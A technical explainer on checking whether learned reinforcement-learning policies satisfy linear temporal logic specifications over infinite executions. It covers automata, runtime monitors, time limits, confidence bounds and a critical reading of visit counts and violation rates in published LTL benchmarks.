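# Evaluating whether learned policies satisfy temporal specifications over infinite executions

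## What does it mean for a learned policy to satisfy a specification forever?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

Some tasks for learned policies have no end point. A delivery robot should stay out of a forbidden zone for as long as it runs, a patrol robot should keep returning to each of its stations, and a pendulum should swing up and then remain upright. These requirements concern infinite executions, but every test of a trained policy stops after finitely many steps. Researchers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.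 Asking whether a policy satisfies an LTL formula requires a model of the environment, a way to tell which facts hold in each state, and a precise definition of what it means for a policy to satisfy a formula.

### Policies, runs and labels

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an MDP as having a set S of states, a set A of actions, an initial state s₀, and a function P that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. In reinforcement learning, the learner does not know P and sees only the transitions it samples. Many robotics papers allow continuous states and draw s₀ from a distribution μ instead of fixing it.

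A policy π maps each state to a distribution over actions. A more general policy may also use the history of the execution, and some specifications require this. Once the policy is fixed, it and the environment form a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state. If the policy has memory, the chain's states must include it. Each execution of the chain is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, called a run. The chain assigns probabilities to sets of runs, so "the probability that the robot never enters the red zone" is a definite number even though no one can observe an infinite run in full.

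LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as *red* or *blue*, rather than from positions or velocities. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there. Applying L to each state in a run gives the run's trace, L(s₀), L(s₁), …, and the trace alone determines whether the run satisfies the formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for policies that take LTL tasks. In its navigation tasks, the environment computes the labels by checking the robot's position against coloured regions, and in its robot-arm tasks it uses contact information.

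Converting a run into a trace of labels deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. If the region labelled *red* omits part of the real hazard, a run can satisfy "never red" and still hit the hazard. The trace also misses a violation if the robot crosses a corner of the red region between two time steps.

### The formulas

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) presents a method for training one policy to carry out many LTL tasks. Its formulas consist of propositions, "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). Here, w is a trace and w[i…] is the part of it from step i onward.

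- X φ holds on w if φ holds on w[1…], that is, one step later.
- φ U ψ holds on w if there is some step j at which ψ holds on w[j…], and φ holds on w[i…] for every i before j.

The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to become true at some point, so a trace on which φ holds forever but ψ never becomes true does not satisfy it. In practice, specifications mostly use two abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

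Combining these operators gives the kinds of specification that recur throughout the literature:

| Class | Formula | Task for a robot | A run violates it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬red | never enter the red zone | red holds at even one step |
| Reachability | F blue | get to the blue zone at least once | blue holds at no step |
| Recurrence | GF blue ∧ GF green | keep returning to both zones | after some step, one of the colours never holds again |
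| Persistence | FG green | get to the green zone and, in the end, stay | green fails at infinitely many steps |
| Response | G(blue → F green) | after any visit to blue, get to green | green never holds at or after some visit to blue |

Three textbook control problems fit the same scheme. Yang and colleagues write Cart-Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, as G up. They write Mountain-Car, in which a weak car must climb a hill, as F goal, and Pendulum-Swing-Up as FG up.

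GF and FG are easy to confuse. GF blue means that for every step, blue holds at that step or a later one. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that visits blue at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies it, even though its absences grow without limit. FG green means that from some step on, green always holds. Before then, the robot can leave green any finite number of times, however late. Every run that satisfies FG green also satisfies GF green, but the converse is false, because a robot that moves back and forth forever between green and a separate zone satisfies GF green but not FG green.

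A robot can satisfy the response formula G(blue → F green) by never visiting blue, which is a good reason to pair the formula with GF blue, as one of the tasks in SpecRLBench does. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) places response formulas within the recurrence class. They belong there because the robot must return infinitely often to a point where no visit to blue still requires a visit to green.

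Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, who introduced this classification, defined it independently of how a formula is written. Their definition uses a test that each finite prefix of a trace either passes or fails. A safety property holds when every prefix passes, and a reachability property (their word is "guarantee") holds when at least one does. A recurrence property holds when infinitely many prefixes pass, and a persistence property holds when all but finitely many pass, as *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) recalls. A finite run has only finitely many prefixes, so it can never show by itself whether GF blue or FG green holds. The same paper recalls that every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of recurrence and persistence properties joined by "and" and "or". A method that can evaluate such combinations can therefore evaluate every LTL formula.

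### Reaching a target and staying there

Two composite specifications dominate work on control. Let *target* hold in the states the system should get to and *unsafe* in the states it must not enter. The reach-avoid specification is

¬unsafe U target,

and the reach-avoid-stay specification is

G ¬unsafe ∧ FG target.

A cart drives toward its goal, a strip of floor with a wall behind it. It is on its way during steps 0 to 2 and on the strip at steps 3 and 4. It is moving too fast to stop, so it is past the strip at step 5 and hits the wall, which is unsafe, at step 6. This run satisfies reach-avoid because the cart reached the strip safely at step 3, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. The run fails both halves of reach-avoid-stay because the cart doesn't stay on the strip and it hits the wall.

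If the cart instead brakes at step 5, rolls back onto the strip at step 8 and stays there forever, it satisfies both specifications, even though it left the strip earlier. If it swings back and forth across the strip forever without touching the wall, it satisfies reach-avoid, G ¬unsafe and even GF target, but fails reach-avoid-stay.

The example is realistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes vehicles that enter the target too fast to remain inside, and notes that reach-avoid only requires the trajectory to touch the target momentarily. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), which presents a software tool for proving properties of dynamical systems, likewise warns that a trajectory satisfying its reach-while-avoid property may leave the goal and then enter the unsafe set.

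Definitions vary slightly between papers. Chenevert and colleagues also require the system to be safe at the moment of arrival, which the until formula does not. The two definitions agree whenever the target and the unsafe set do not overlap. Edwards and colleagues also have a variant with a small goal set inside a larger final set. The system must avoid the unsafe set until it enters the goal, and from then on remain in the final set. In LTL, this is ¬unsafe U (goal ∧ G final). Readers who see "reach and stay" in a results table should check which set the system must stay in.

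### From formula to automaton

Checking a formula against a trace directly from the definitions means examining infinitely many suffixes. An automaton replaces this with updating a state at each step. The type commonly used with MDPs is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), a finite machine that reads the trace one label set at a time and moves between states, some of which are accepting. Its only choices are jumps, which consume no input and lead to a part of the machine where every further move is determined. The LDBA accepts a trace if some set of choices lets it visit an accepting state infinitely often.

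Jackermeier and Abate illustrate this with the formula (FG a) ∨ F b, which means "eventually a forever, or b at least once". The automaton starts in q₀, which is not accepting. If it reads b, it moves to q₁, an accepting state, and stays there because F b is now permanently true. At any time in q₀, it may instead jump to q₂, which is also accepting. From q₂, it accepts only if a holds at every step from then on.

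Suppose b never holds on a trace, while a holds at step 1, fails at step 2, and holds at every step from 3 onward. A jump to q₂ succeeds only if a holds at every step after it, so a jump just before step 1 fails at step 2. If the automaton never jumps, it stays in q₀ forever and visits no accepting state. If it jumps just before step 3, it stays in q₂ forever. One successful choice is enough for the automaton to accept the trace, and this is the correct result because FG a holds on it.

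A Büchi automaton for FG a has to guess, because no deterministic one accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG a. If one existed, it would accept the trace in which a always holds, so it would reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If a then failed for one step and held forever after, the trace would still satisfy FG a, so the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again. Repeating this, with a failing once after each such visit, produces a trace in which a fails infinitely often and the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton would therefore accept a trace that violates FG a. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) notes more generally that deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every property of this kind. Other deterministic automata can, but they need a more complicated acceptance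 rule.

The next step is to run the environment and the automaton together as one system, called the product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q tracks progress through the specification. An ordinary action updates s according to P and q according to the labels of s. A jump changes only q, and the policy decides when to take it, so jumps become extra actions.

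The pair also gives the policy the memory it needs. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must carry a cube back and forth between two positions indefinitely. When the cube is halfway between them, a snapshot doesn't show which position comes next, but q does. Training code updates q after each step instead of constructing the full product. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) used this approach to learn policies for LTL tasks without first learning a model of the environment.

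In the product, the temporal formula becomes the condition that the run must visit an accepting state infinitely often. Papers often report the number of such visits in a test of fixed length, which is a different quantity. Whether the condition has the same probability as the original formula is a subtler question.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the probability that the trace satisfies the specification from the probability that the product run meets the acceptance condition. The second probability is never larger than the first, and it can be much smaller because the policy must choose each jump or other automaton move without seeing the future. For example, an automaton may accept every infinite sequence over two symbols but require each symbol to be guessed in advance. If a fair coin generates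 the sequence, the specification holds with probability 1, but the probability of guessing every symbol correctly is 0. The usual LDBA constructions avoid this problem because the best achievable values of the two probabilities are equal on every finite MDP. Hasanbeig and colleagues caution that some other LDBA constructions are unsuitable for computing probabilities.

Even though the best values agree, a particular trained policy can satisfy the formula without its product run being accepted, because it may have learned to jump badly. Suppose a robot enters the a region, stays there forever and never takes the jump to q₂. Its trace satisfies FG a, but its product run contains no accepting state. For a given policy, the probability of acceptance in the product is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the formula holds, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only when the automaton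 is deterministic.

### Three claims about one policy

"The policy satisfies φ" can stand for three statements of very different strength.

The claim that a policy satisfies a specification φ forever may be about a single infinite run τ. It is then written τ ⊨ φ and is either true or false, with no probability involved. A policy that acts at random, or acts in a random environment, can produce one run that satisfies φ and another that violates it.

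The claim that a learned policy π satisfies a specification φ forever may be about the satisfaction probability, Pr(π ⊨ φ), which is the probability that an infinite run of the policy satisfies φ. This probability depends on the policy, the environment and the distribution of initial states. A probability of 1 does not guarantee that every run satisfies φ. For example, if a robot has a one-in-ten chance of entering the blue zone at each step, the chance that it is still outside after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The robot therefore satisfies F blue with probability 1, even though a run that never enters the blue zone is possible.

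A claim that a policy satisfies a specification may also cover every initial state in a given set. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) defines a reach-avoid specification by a target set, an unsafe set and a threshold ρ, and requires the reach-avoid probability to be at least ρ from every state in a given set of initial states. An average over initial states can hide a violation of this requirement. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in any of 100 cells, always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the last. Its average satisfaction probability is 0.99, but the claim "at least 0.9 from every start" is false. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) goes further and gives each initial state its own lower bound on the satisfaction probability, with examples that include an inverted pendulum kept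 upright by a neural network.

When the model contains no randomness, the claim about a set of initial states has no probability threshold. Edwards and colleagues require the property to hold for every trajectory that begins in the initial set. Chenevert and colleagues instead let an adversary choose disturbances within fixed bounds and require success against all of them. Their central definition describes the states from which *some* policy succeeds. Whether a state belongs to this set depends on the task, not on the trained policy, which may still fail from there.

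In all three statements, π is one particular policy after training has ended. If the network takes the formula as an input, as Jackermeier and Abate's does, π means the network together with one formula, the automaton the network follows, and the rule it uses for jumps. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) treats checking a fixed policy and learning one from scratch as separate uses of its method.

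Yang and colleagues instead evaluate the learning algorithm, which they define as a rule that turns sampled transitions into a policy. They ask whether, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the resulting policy comes within ε of the best achievable satisfaction probability. This criterion involves two probabilities, one over the samples and one over the policy's executions. Because it is relative to the best achievable policy, it doesn't guarantee that the formula is likely to be satisfied. If no policy can satisfy the formula with probability above 0.3, even an algorithm that always finds the best policy will return one that fails with probability at least 0.7.

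*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures the variation between training runs separately from the variation between repeated executions of one trained policy. Published success rates often combine the two. Jackermeier and Abate trained each method five times from different random seeds and tested each policy on 500 episodes. On one task in a continuous environment called FlatWorld, the older method LTL2Action had a mean success rate of 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.50 across seeds. Five rates between 0 and 1 can have that mean and spread only if some of the policies succeeded almost always and others almost never. The mean of 0.63 therefore summarises the training method and is not the success rate of any policy it produced.

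## What can a finite run show about an infinite one?

A test records only the beginning of an infinite run. If every possible continuation would satisfy the specification, the run has already succeeded, and if every continuation would violate it, the run has already failed. Otherwise, the result depends on steps the test didn't record.

### Good, bad and inconclusive prefixes

Runtime verification, which checks programs while they execute, is built on this idea. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines three values for a formula on a finite prefix u of a trace. The value is true if uσ satisfies the formula for every infinite continuation σ, in which case u is called a good prefix. It is false if uσ violates the formula for every σ, in which case u is a bad prefix, and inconclusive otherwise. The checker can stop at a good or bad prefix because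 no continuation can change the value.

One example comes from C++ programs, which can start a thread before initialising the objects it needs. The formula ¬spawn U init requires the program to initialise the objects and to start no thread before then. The verdict on a run becomes true if init happens first and false if spawn happens first. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive. A checker with only two verdicts would have to call the run correct or faulty before either event had happened.

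Bauer and colleagues compute the value by building one Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation. A prefix is bad if the first automaton cannot accept any continuation of it. The same test on the second automaton finds the good prefixes. The resulting monitor reports a verdict at the earliest possible step, but in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

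An older distinction explains which formulas can have bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property P as a set of infinite executions and define two classes:

- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, while a liveness property has no bad prefixes, since every finite run can be continued into one that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property, P̄, contains every execution whose prefixes can all be continued into executions in P. The liveness property, L, contains every execution except those that are in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of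 P̄ and L is exactly P.

L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none in P, all its continuations lie outside P̄, so they are in L.

Reach-avoid splits into a safety property, "unsafe does not happen before target", and a liveness property, "target eventually happens". Reach-avoid-stay splits into G ¬unsafe (safety) and FG target (liveness). In both cases, a finite run can show that a policy violates the safety property, but never that it violates the liveness property.

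### What each class allows

The table assumes that any combination of labels could occur at any future step.

| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G a | No, a may fail later | Yes, once a fails |
| F a | Yes, once a holds | No, a may hold later |
| ¬unsafe U target | Yes, on safe arrival | Yes, if unsafe comes first |
| GF a | No | No |
| FG a | No | No |
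| G(blue → F green) | No | No |
| G ¬unsafe ∧ FG target | No | Yes, but only by entering unsafe |
| a ∧ X a | Yes, after two steps | Yes, within two steps |

No finite prefix determines whether a run satisfies GF a or FG a. If a holds at every later step, the run satisfies both formulas, and if a fails at every later step, it violates both, even if a held at each of the first million steps. Bauer and colleagues call such a prefix ugly, because neither it nor any finite extension of it is good or bad. They call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. GF a is not monitorable, since even the empty prefix is ugly.

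A monitor may never reach a verdict on a run, even when the formula is monitorable. The formula G ¬unsafe ∧ FG target is monitorable because, after any prefix, the run could still enter the unsafe set and produce a verdict. If the policy is safe, the verdict never arrives, whether or not the system stays in the target. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. A trace on which only p ever holds satisfies this formula and one on which only q ever holds violates it, but the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step of both.

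The formula in the last row of the table is what Yang and colleagues call finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. A test of H steps is therefore enough to tell whether that run satisfies it.

Each verdict in the table applies to a single run, not to the policy as a whole. However, one violating run is enough to show that not all of the policy's runs satisfy the formula.

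### When a repeated state proves what happens forever

The table allows continuations that the policy and its environment could never produce. Knowing more about the policy and environment rules out some of these continuations, and in one case leaves only one.

Suppose the environment and the policy are both deterministic, and the tester records the full product state x, including everything that affects the next step. Then xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) for some fixed function f. If the states at steps i and j are equal, with i < j, then the states at steps i + 1 and j + 1 are also equal, and so are all later pairs. The run therefore repeats a loop of length j − i forever.

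The tester can now read the answer from a finite list of states. G a holds if a holds at every step before j, and F a holds if a holds at at least one of those steps. GF a holds if a holds at some step in the loop, and FG a holds if a holds at every step in the loop.

LetterWorld, an environment used by Jackermeier and Abate, is a 7 by 7 grid with letters in some of its cells. An agent that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. For a fixed layout of letters, the agent's position is one of 49 cells. Take the task of visiting a, b and c infinitely often while never entering e:

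GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c ∧ G ¬e.

An automaton with five states can track the specification: "waiting for a", "waiting for b", "waiting for c", "round complete" (accepting) and "failed". The product has 49 × 5 = 245 states. A run of 245 steps contains 246 states, counting the initial one, so at least one state must repeat.

The repeat often comes much earlier. Suppose one row of the grid reads a, blank, b, blank, c, blank, blank, and the policy always moves right. The agent starts on a with the automaton waiting for a. The automaton reaches "round complete" at step 5, and at step 7 the agent is back on a with the automaton again waiting for a. These seven steps prove that the product run will visit the accepting state at steps 5, 12, 19 and so on forever. The row contains no e, so the same steps also prove G ¬e.

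The comparison has to include the automaton's state. If b and c swap places in the row, the agent is back on a at step 7, but the automaton is waiting for c and has not yet visited its accepting state. A tester who compared only cells would see a loop with no accepting state and wrongly conclude that the policy fails. The automaton actually reaches its accepting state at step 10, and the full product state repeats at step 14. (If the automaton has jumps, even a true loop with no accepting state may only mean that the policy jumped badly, so it is safer to read the labels in the loop.)

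The argument fails if anything outside the recorded state can change what happens next.

If a policy samples its actions, as Jackermeier and Abate's policies do, a repeated state shows that a loop is possible but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay in it. Suppose an agent leaves a loop with probability 0.01 on each lap. It has about a 61% chance of completing 50 laps without leaving, but only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

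A repeated cell and automaton state do not prove that a run will loop forever if hidden state also affects the agent. Suppose the agent has a battery that starts with 10,000 units and loses one per step. The cell and automaton state repeat at step 7, but the battery level does not, and the agent stops at step 10,000. The layout of letters matters for the same reason, because although it is constant within a run, a loop found on one layout does not show that the agent will loop on another.

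A policy with internal memory can act differently on two visits to the same product state. Jackermeier and Abate's method chooses a sequence of subgoals and follows it until the automaton changes state, so two visits to the same cell with the same automaton state can follow different sequences. The recorded state must therefore include the stored sequence. If there are three possible sequences, the bound rises from 245 steps to 735.

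In continuous environments, a robot's position and velocity almost never repeat exactly. A near repeat does not show that the behavior will continue forever, because a small difference can grow with each cycle. Proofs for such systems instead show that the system never leaves some set of states.

### Why a time limit is neither success nor failure

Most test runs end without repeating a state, and the reason they end matters. *Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for the widely used reinforcement learning interface Gymnasium, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches an end state of the environment, such as a robot having fallen over. It is truncated when something external, usually a time limit, stops it. The system would have moved on from the last state of a truncated episode, so that state is not an end state.

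Termination can settle whether an infinite run satisfies a specification. Alpern and Schneider turn a terminated execution into an infinite one by repeating its final state. In ZoneEnv, another of Jackermeier and Abate's environments, touching a wall ends the episode. Under this convention, a robot that hits a wall outside the blue zone violates GF blue, because it never visits blue again.

Treating the last state of a truncated run as if it repeated forever would give arbitrary answers. A robot crossing the green zone at step 1,000 would count as staying there forever, and a robot between two patrol stations would count as never visiting either again. The correct verdict at a time limit is the one the observed prefix already supports, which is often "inconclusive".

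Suppose that in 100 test runs of a reach-avoid task, the robot reaches the target safely in 80, enters the unsafe set first in 5, and is still driving when time runs out in 15. Without a time limit, between 80 and 95 of these runs would have succeeded. The success rate within the limit is 0.80, but using it as an estimate of the satisfaction probability counts the 15 undecided runs as failures.

A time limit is part of the environment if the task ends at a fixed time, but artificial if the task would otherwise continue. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that training code needs to treat the two cases differently. A learner often estimates the value of a state as the next reward r plus a discounted estimate of what follows, r + γv(s′). At a true end state nothing follows, so the estimate is just r. If the code also uses r at an artificial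 time limit, it trains the policy as though nothing after the limit mattered.

Pardo and colleagues corrected this for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Their policy trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million. Older versions of the interface reported both kinds of ending through a single signal called "done", so a reader cannot tell which runs were undecided from a test log that kept only that signal.

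### What 500 clean runs establish

A run that reaches its time limit without a violation leaves G a undecided, but many such runs together provide some evidence about the probability of a violation within that limit.

Suppose a tester runs one policy 500 times for 1,000 steps and sees no violation. Let p be the probability that a run violates the specification within 1,000 steps. The chance of 500 clean runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

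p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006,

so the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 0.6%. If p were higher than this, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The bound does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.6%, which would require a prior belief about p. With one violation in the 500 runs, the bound would be about 0.95%.

Yang and colleagues use the same arithmetic for single transitions. If a transition has probability p at each step, the chance of seeing it in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any fixed N, a small enough p makes that chance negligible. Their theorem on learning from finitely many samples relies on this fact.

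So far the bound covers only the first 1,000 steps. Extending it requires an assumption about later steps, and the simplest is that the risk h of a first violation is the same at every step. The test then amounts to 500,000 clean steps, and the upper bound on h is 1 − 0.05^(1/500,000), or about 6 in a million. At that level of risk, the share of runs without a violation falls as follows:

| Steps | Share of runs with no violation |
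|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% |
| 100,000 | 54.9% |
| 500,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% |

A policy that passed all 500 test runs could still fail in almost every run of a million steps. The test covered half a million steps in total, so it cannot rule out a constant failure risk of 6 in a million per step. At that risk, the policy would have about a 0.05 chance of passing the whole test and about a 0.05² chance, or 0.25%, of completing a million steps without failing. The true risk may be far lower.

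Over an infinite run, the policy satisfies G a with probability 1 if h is 0 and with probability 0 if h is positive, because (1 − h)^T approaches 0 as T grows. No number of clean finite runs can rule out a small positive h, so the test cannot show which case holds.

Reachability is easier to show with finite runs, because a robot permanently satisfies F blue once it reaches blue. If all 500 runs reach blue within 1,000 steps, the 95% lower confidence bound on the probability of F blue is about 99.4%, and this bound applies to infinite runs without any assumption about later steps.

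### What the numbers assume

The bound multiplies 500 probabilities together, which is valid only if the runs are independent. If a test uses each of 50 random seeds ten times, and the seed determines everything that happens, the test contains only 50 independent runs. The upper bound on p is then about 5.8% instead of 0.6%.

The runs must also come from the policy being evaluated. Suppose a tester pools 500 runs from each of five policies, as Jackermeier and Abate did. If none of the 2,500 runs contains a violation, the upper bound on the average violation probability of the five policies is about 0.12%. One policy could still have a violation probability near 0.6% if the other four had a probability of zero.

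Using the same test to choose a policy and to evaluate it causes another error. Suppose a developer tests 20 saved versions of a policy, each with a true violation probability of 0.6% per run. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The developer can avoid this error by testing the chosen version again on new runs.

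The test's start distribution and environment have to match those of deployment. Suppose the policy always fails from a certain corner, and 0.1% of test runs start there. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 runs starts in the corner and the test misses this failure. If robots in use start there half the time, at least half of their runs fail. The bound on p was correct for the test distribution, but it does not apply to the deployment distribution.

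Constant risk is the hardest assumption to defend. Pardo and colleagues trained a version of Hopper to travel as far as possible in 300 steps and gave the policy the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit. They note that it would generally fall if the simulation continued. Its risk of falling is low for most of the episode and then rises sharply, so extrapolating from the earlier steps would greatly underestimate the later risk.

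Risk can also fall over time. A walking robot may be most likely to fall while it gets up to speed and then settle into a stable gait. In that case, the 0.25% figure is much too pessimistic. Without an assumption about later steps, 500 clean runs of 1,000 steps are compatible with any survival rate at a million steps, from 0% to 100%.

A tester can avoid assuming constant risk by running the policy for the full million steps. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such runs are free of violations, the tester needs 299 clean runs, or about 300 million steps. Assuming constant risk would allow shorter runs, but the total number of steps would be almost the same.

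None of these calculations applies directly to GF blue or FG green, because nothing that happens within 1,000 steps can violate either. A tester can replace GF blue with a bounded requirement that a finite run can violate, such as "blue holds at least once in every 200 consecutive steps". The bounded requirement is stricter, so a robot that returns to blue every 300 steps fails it but satisfies GF blue.

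## What do counts of accepting states and discounted returns measure?

No finite run can show that a policy satisfies GF blue or FG green, so papers that test policies on such tasks report a substitute. Most of them count how often the run visits an accepting state of the automaton. Training often uses a discounted return, which rewards the same visits but gives less weight to later ones. Both the count and the return measure progress over a limited time. Neither estimates the satisfaction probability, and both can rank a policy that almost surely fails above one that never fails.

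### How the count works

To count accepting visits, a tester runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, tracks the automaton's state, and counts the steps where that state is accepting. The tester repeats this over many runs, usually with several policies from different training seeds, and reports the mean count.

Jackermeier and Abate used this measure to compare their method, DeepLTL, with GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that learns to reach single goals and chains them by searching the automaton. GCRL-LTL was the only earlier method they knew of that could take arbitrary new LTL tasks and handle infinite ones. For each method, they ran five policies 500 times each. The table gives mean visits, with the standard deviation across the five policies.

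| Environment | Specification | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | GF(e ∧ (¬a U f)) | 6.74 ± 1.96 | 17.84 ± 0.67 |
| LetterWorld | GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c ∧ GF d ∧ G(¬e ∧ ¬f) | 1.49 ± 0.31 | 3.05 ± 0.47 |
| ZoneEnv | GF blue ∧ GF green | 3.14 ± 0.18 | 4.16 ± 0.61 |
| ZoneEnv | GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ GF yellow ∧ G ¬magenta | 1.31 ± 0.05 | 1.71 ± 0.23 |
| FlatWorld | GF(blue ∧ green) ∧ GF(red ∧ magenta) | 7.20 ± 4.08 | 12.12 ± 0.80 |
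| FlatWorld | GF(aqua ∧ blue) ∧ GF red ∧ GF yellow ∧ G ¬green | 4.64 ± 0.25 | 6.98 ± 1.00 |

In these tasks, each visit to an accepting state corresponds to one completed round of the goals. DeepLTL completed more rounds on average on every task, so it is faster, more reliable or both, but the means don't show which. On the ZoneEnv task with three colours, a mean of 1.71 could come from a slow policy that would keep completing rounds forever or from one that gets stuck after one or two.

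### What SpecRLBench reports

SpecRLBench handles infinite tasks more carefully. Guo and colleagues set the success rate to 0 for all of them, so a run that reaches the time limit without a violation counts as neither a success nor a failure. They report the violation rate, the share of runs that break the safety part of the formula, and the mean number of visits to accepting states in the remaining runs. They tested five policies per method, with 100 runs each. The comparison adds GenZ-LTL, which works on one subgoal at a time and treats avoiding certain states as a hard constraint.

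Each cell below gives the mean visits, then the violation rate.

| Environment and task type | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, response | 6.23; 0.47 | 26.00; 0.21 | 60.49; 0.01 |
| Letter, recurrence | 2.24; 0.56 | 12.95; 0.37 | 49.54; 0.03 |
| Zone, response | 30.41; 0.44 | 43.87; 0.32 | 55.84; 0.05 |
| Zone, recurrence | 30.33; 0.46 | 44.64; 0.34 | 54.91; 0.04 |
| Zone, persistence | 2,047.71; 0.23 | 7,039.35; 0.17 | 8,042.12; 0.04 |
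| Arm, response | 9.59; 0.20 | 9.37; 0.06 | 13.05; 0.01 |
| Arm, recurrence | 9.60; 0.25 | 8.40; 0.06 | 12.03; 0.00 |
| Arm, persistence | 1.88; 0.18 | 0.77; 0.03 | 1.00; 0.00 |

The violation rate is the more reliable of the two numbers. A run that enters a forbidden zone has failed permanently, so the rate estimates a lower bound on the probability that an infinite run fails. The rate also grows with run length. If GenZ-LTL's risk on the Zone recurrence task stayed constant, its 4% violation rate would rise to about 34% over runs ten times as long and 98% over runs a hundred times as long.

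Guo and colleagues observe that most methods violate safety much more often on infinite tasks than on finite ones, and attribute this to the difficulty of staying safe for longer. Longer runs alone would cause some of the increase. In the Letter environment, DeepLTL's successful runs on finite tasks lasted about 7 steps on average for familiar kinds of formula and 14 for unfamiliar ones. On an infinite task, the policy must avoid the forbidden letters until the run ends.

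### Run lengths and rows that don't add up

A count of accepting visits is hard to interpret without the length of the run. Guo and colleagues give a maximum episode length of 75 steps for Letter and 1,000 for Zone, and none for Arm. Those limits cannot apply to the infinite tasks. A run can collect at most about one accepting visit per step, so a mean of 8,042 visits in Zone requires runs of more than 8,000 steps. Each round of the Letter recurrence task visits five different letters, which takes at least five moves. If the automaton registers one visit per round, GenZ-LTL's 49.54 visits require about 248 steps, more than the 75-step limit. A limit of 10,000 steps would fit the Zone numbers, but the paper doesn't state the length.

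Run length matters when comparing visit counts across papers. Jackermeier and Abate's table reports 4.16 visits for DeepLTL when moving between two colours in ZoneEnv, while SpecRLBench reports 44.64 for the same kind of task with a safety constraint added. Because the two papers use different run lengths, the roughly tenfold higher count does not necessarily mean that the method improved.

Two of the Zone rows also measure the same thing. One of the response tasks is

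GF blue ∧ G(blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta),

and one of the recurrence tasks is

GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

If blue holds infinitely often and green follows every visit to blue, then green holds infinitely often too. Conversely, if green holds infinitely often, it follows every visit to blue. The formulas are therefore equivalent, and so are the other two pairs of tasks in these rows. The means are close in Zone, with 55.84 and 54.91 for GenZ-LTL. Arm uses the same formulas, but DeepLTL's means there are 9.37 and 8.40. So two rows can differ by that much even when the policy has to achieve the same thing in both.

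In the Arm persistence row, the mean visit counts are between 0.77 and 1.88, although a gripper that stayed in its target region after the automaton's jump would collect a visit at every step. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since GenZ-LTL completed 12 rounds on the recurrence tasks. Either the gripper leaves the region almost at once, or the policy jumps at the wrong moment or not at all. GenZ-LTL's success rate of 1.00 on finite Arm tasks and its violation rate of 0.00 on this task do not reveal the problem.

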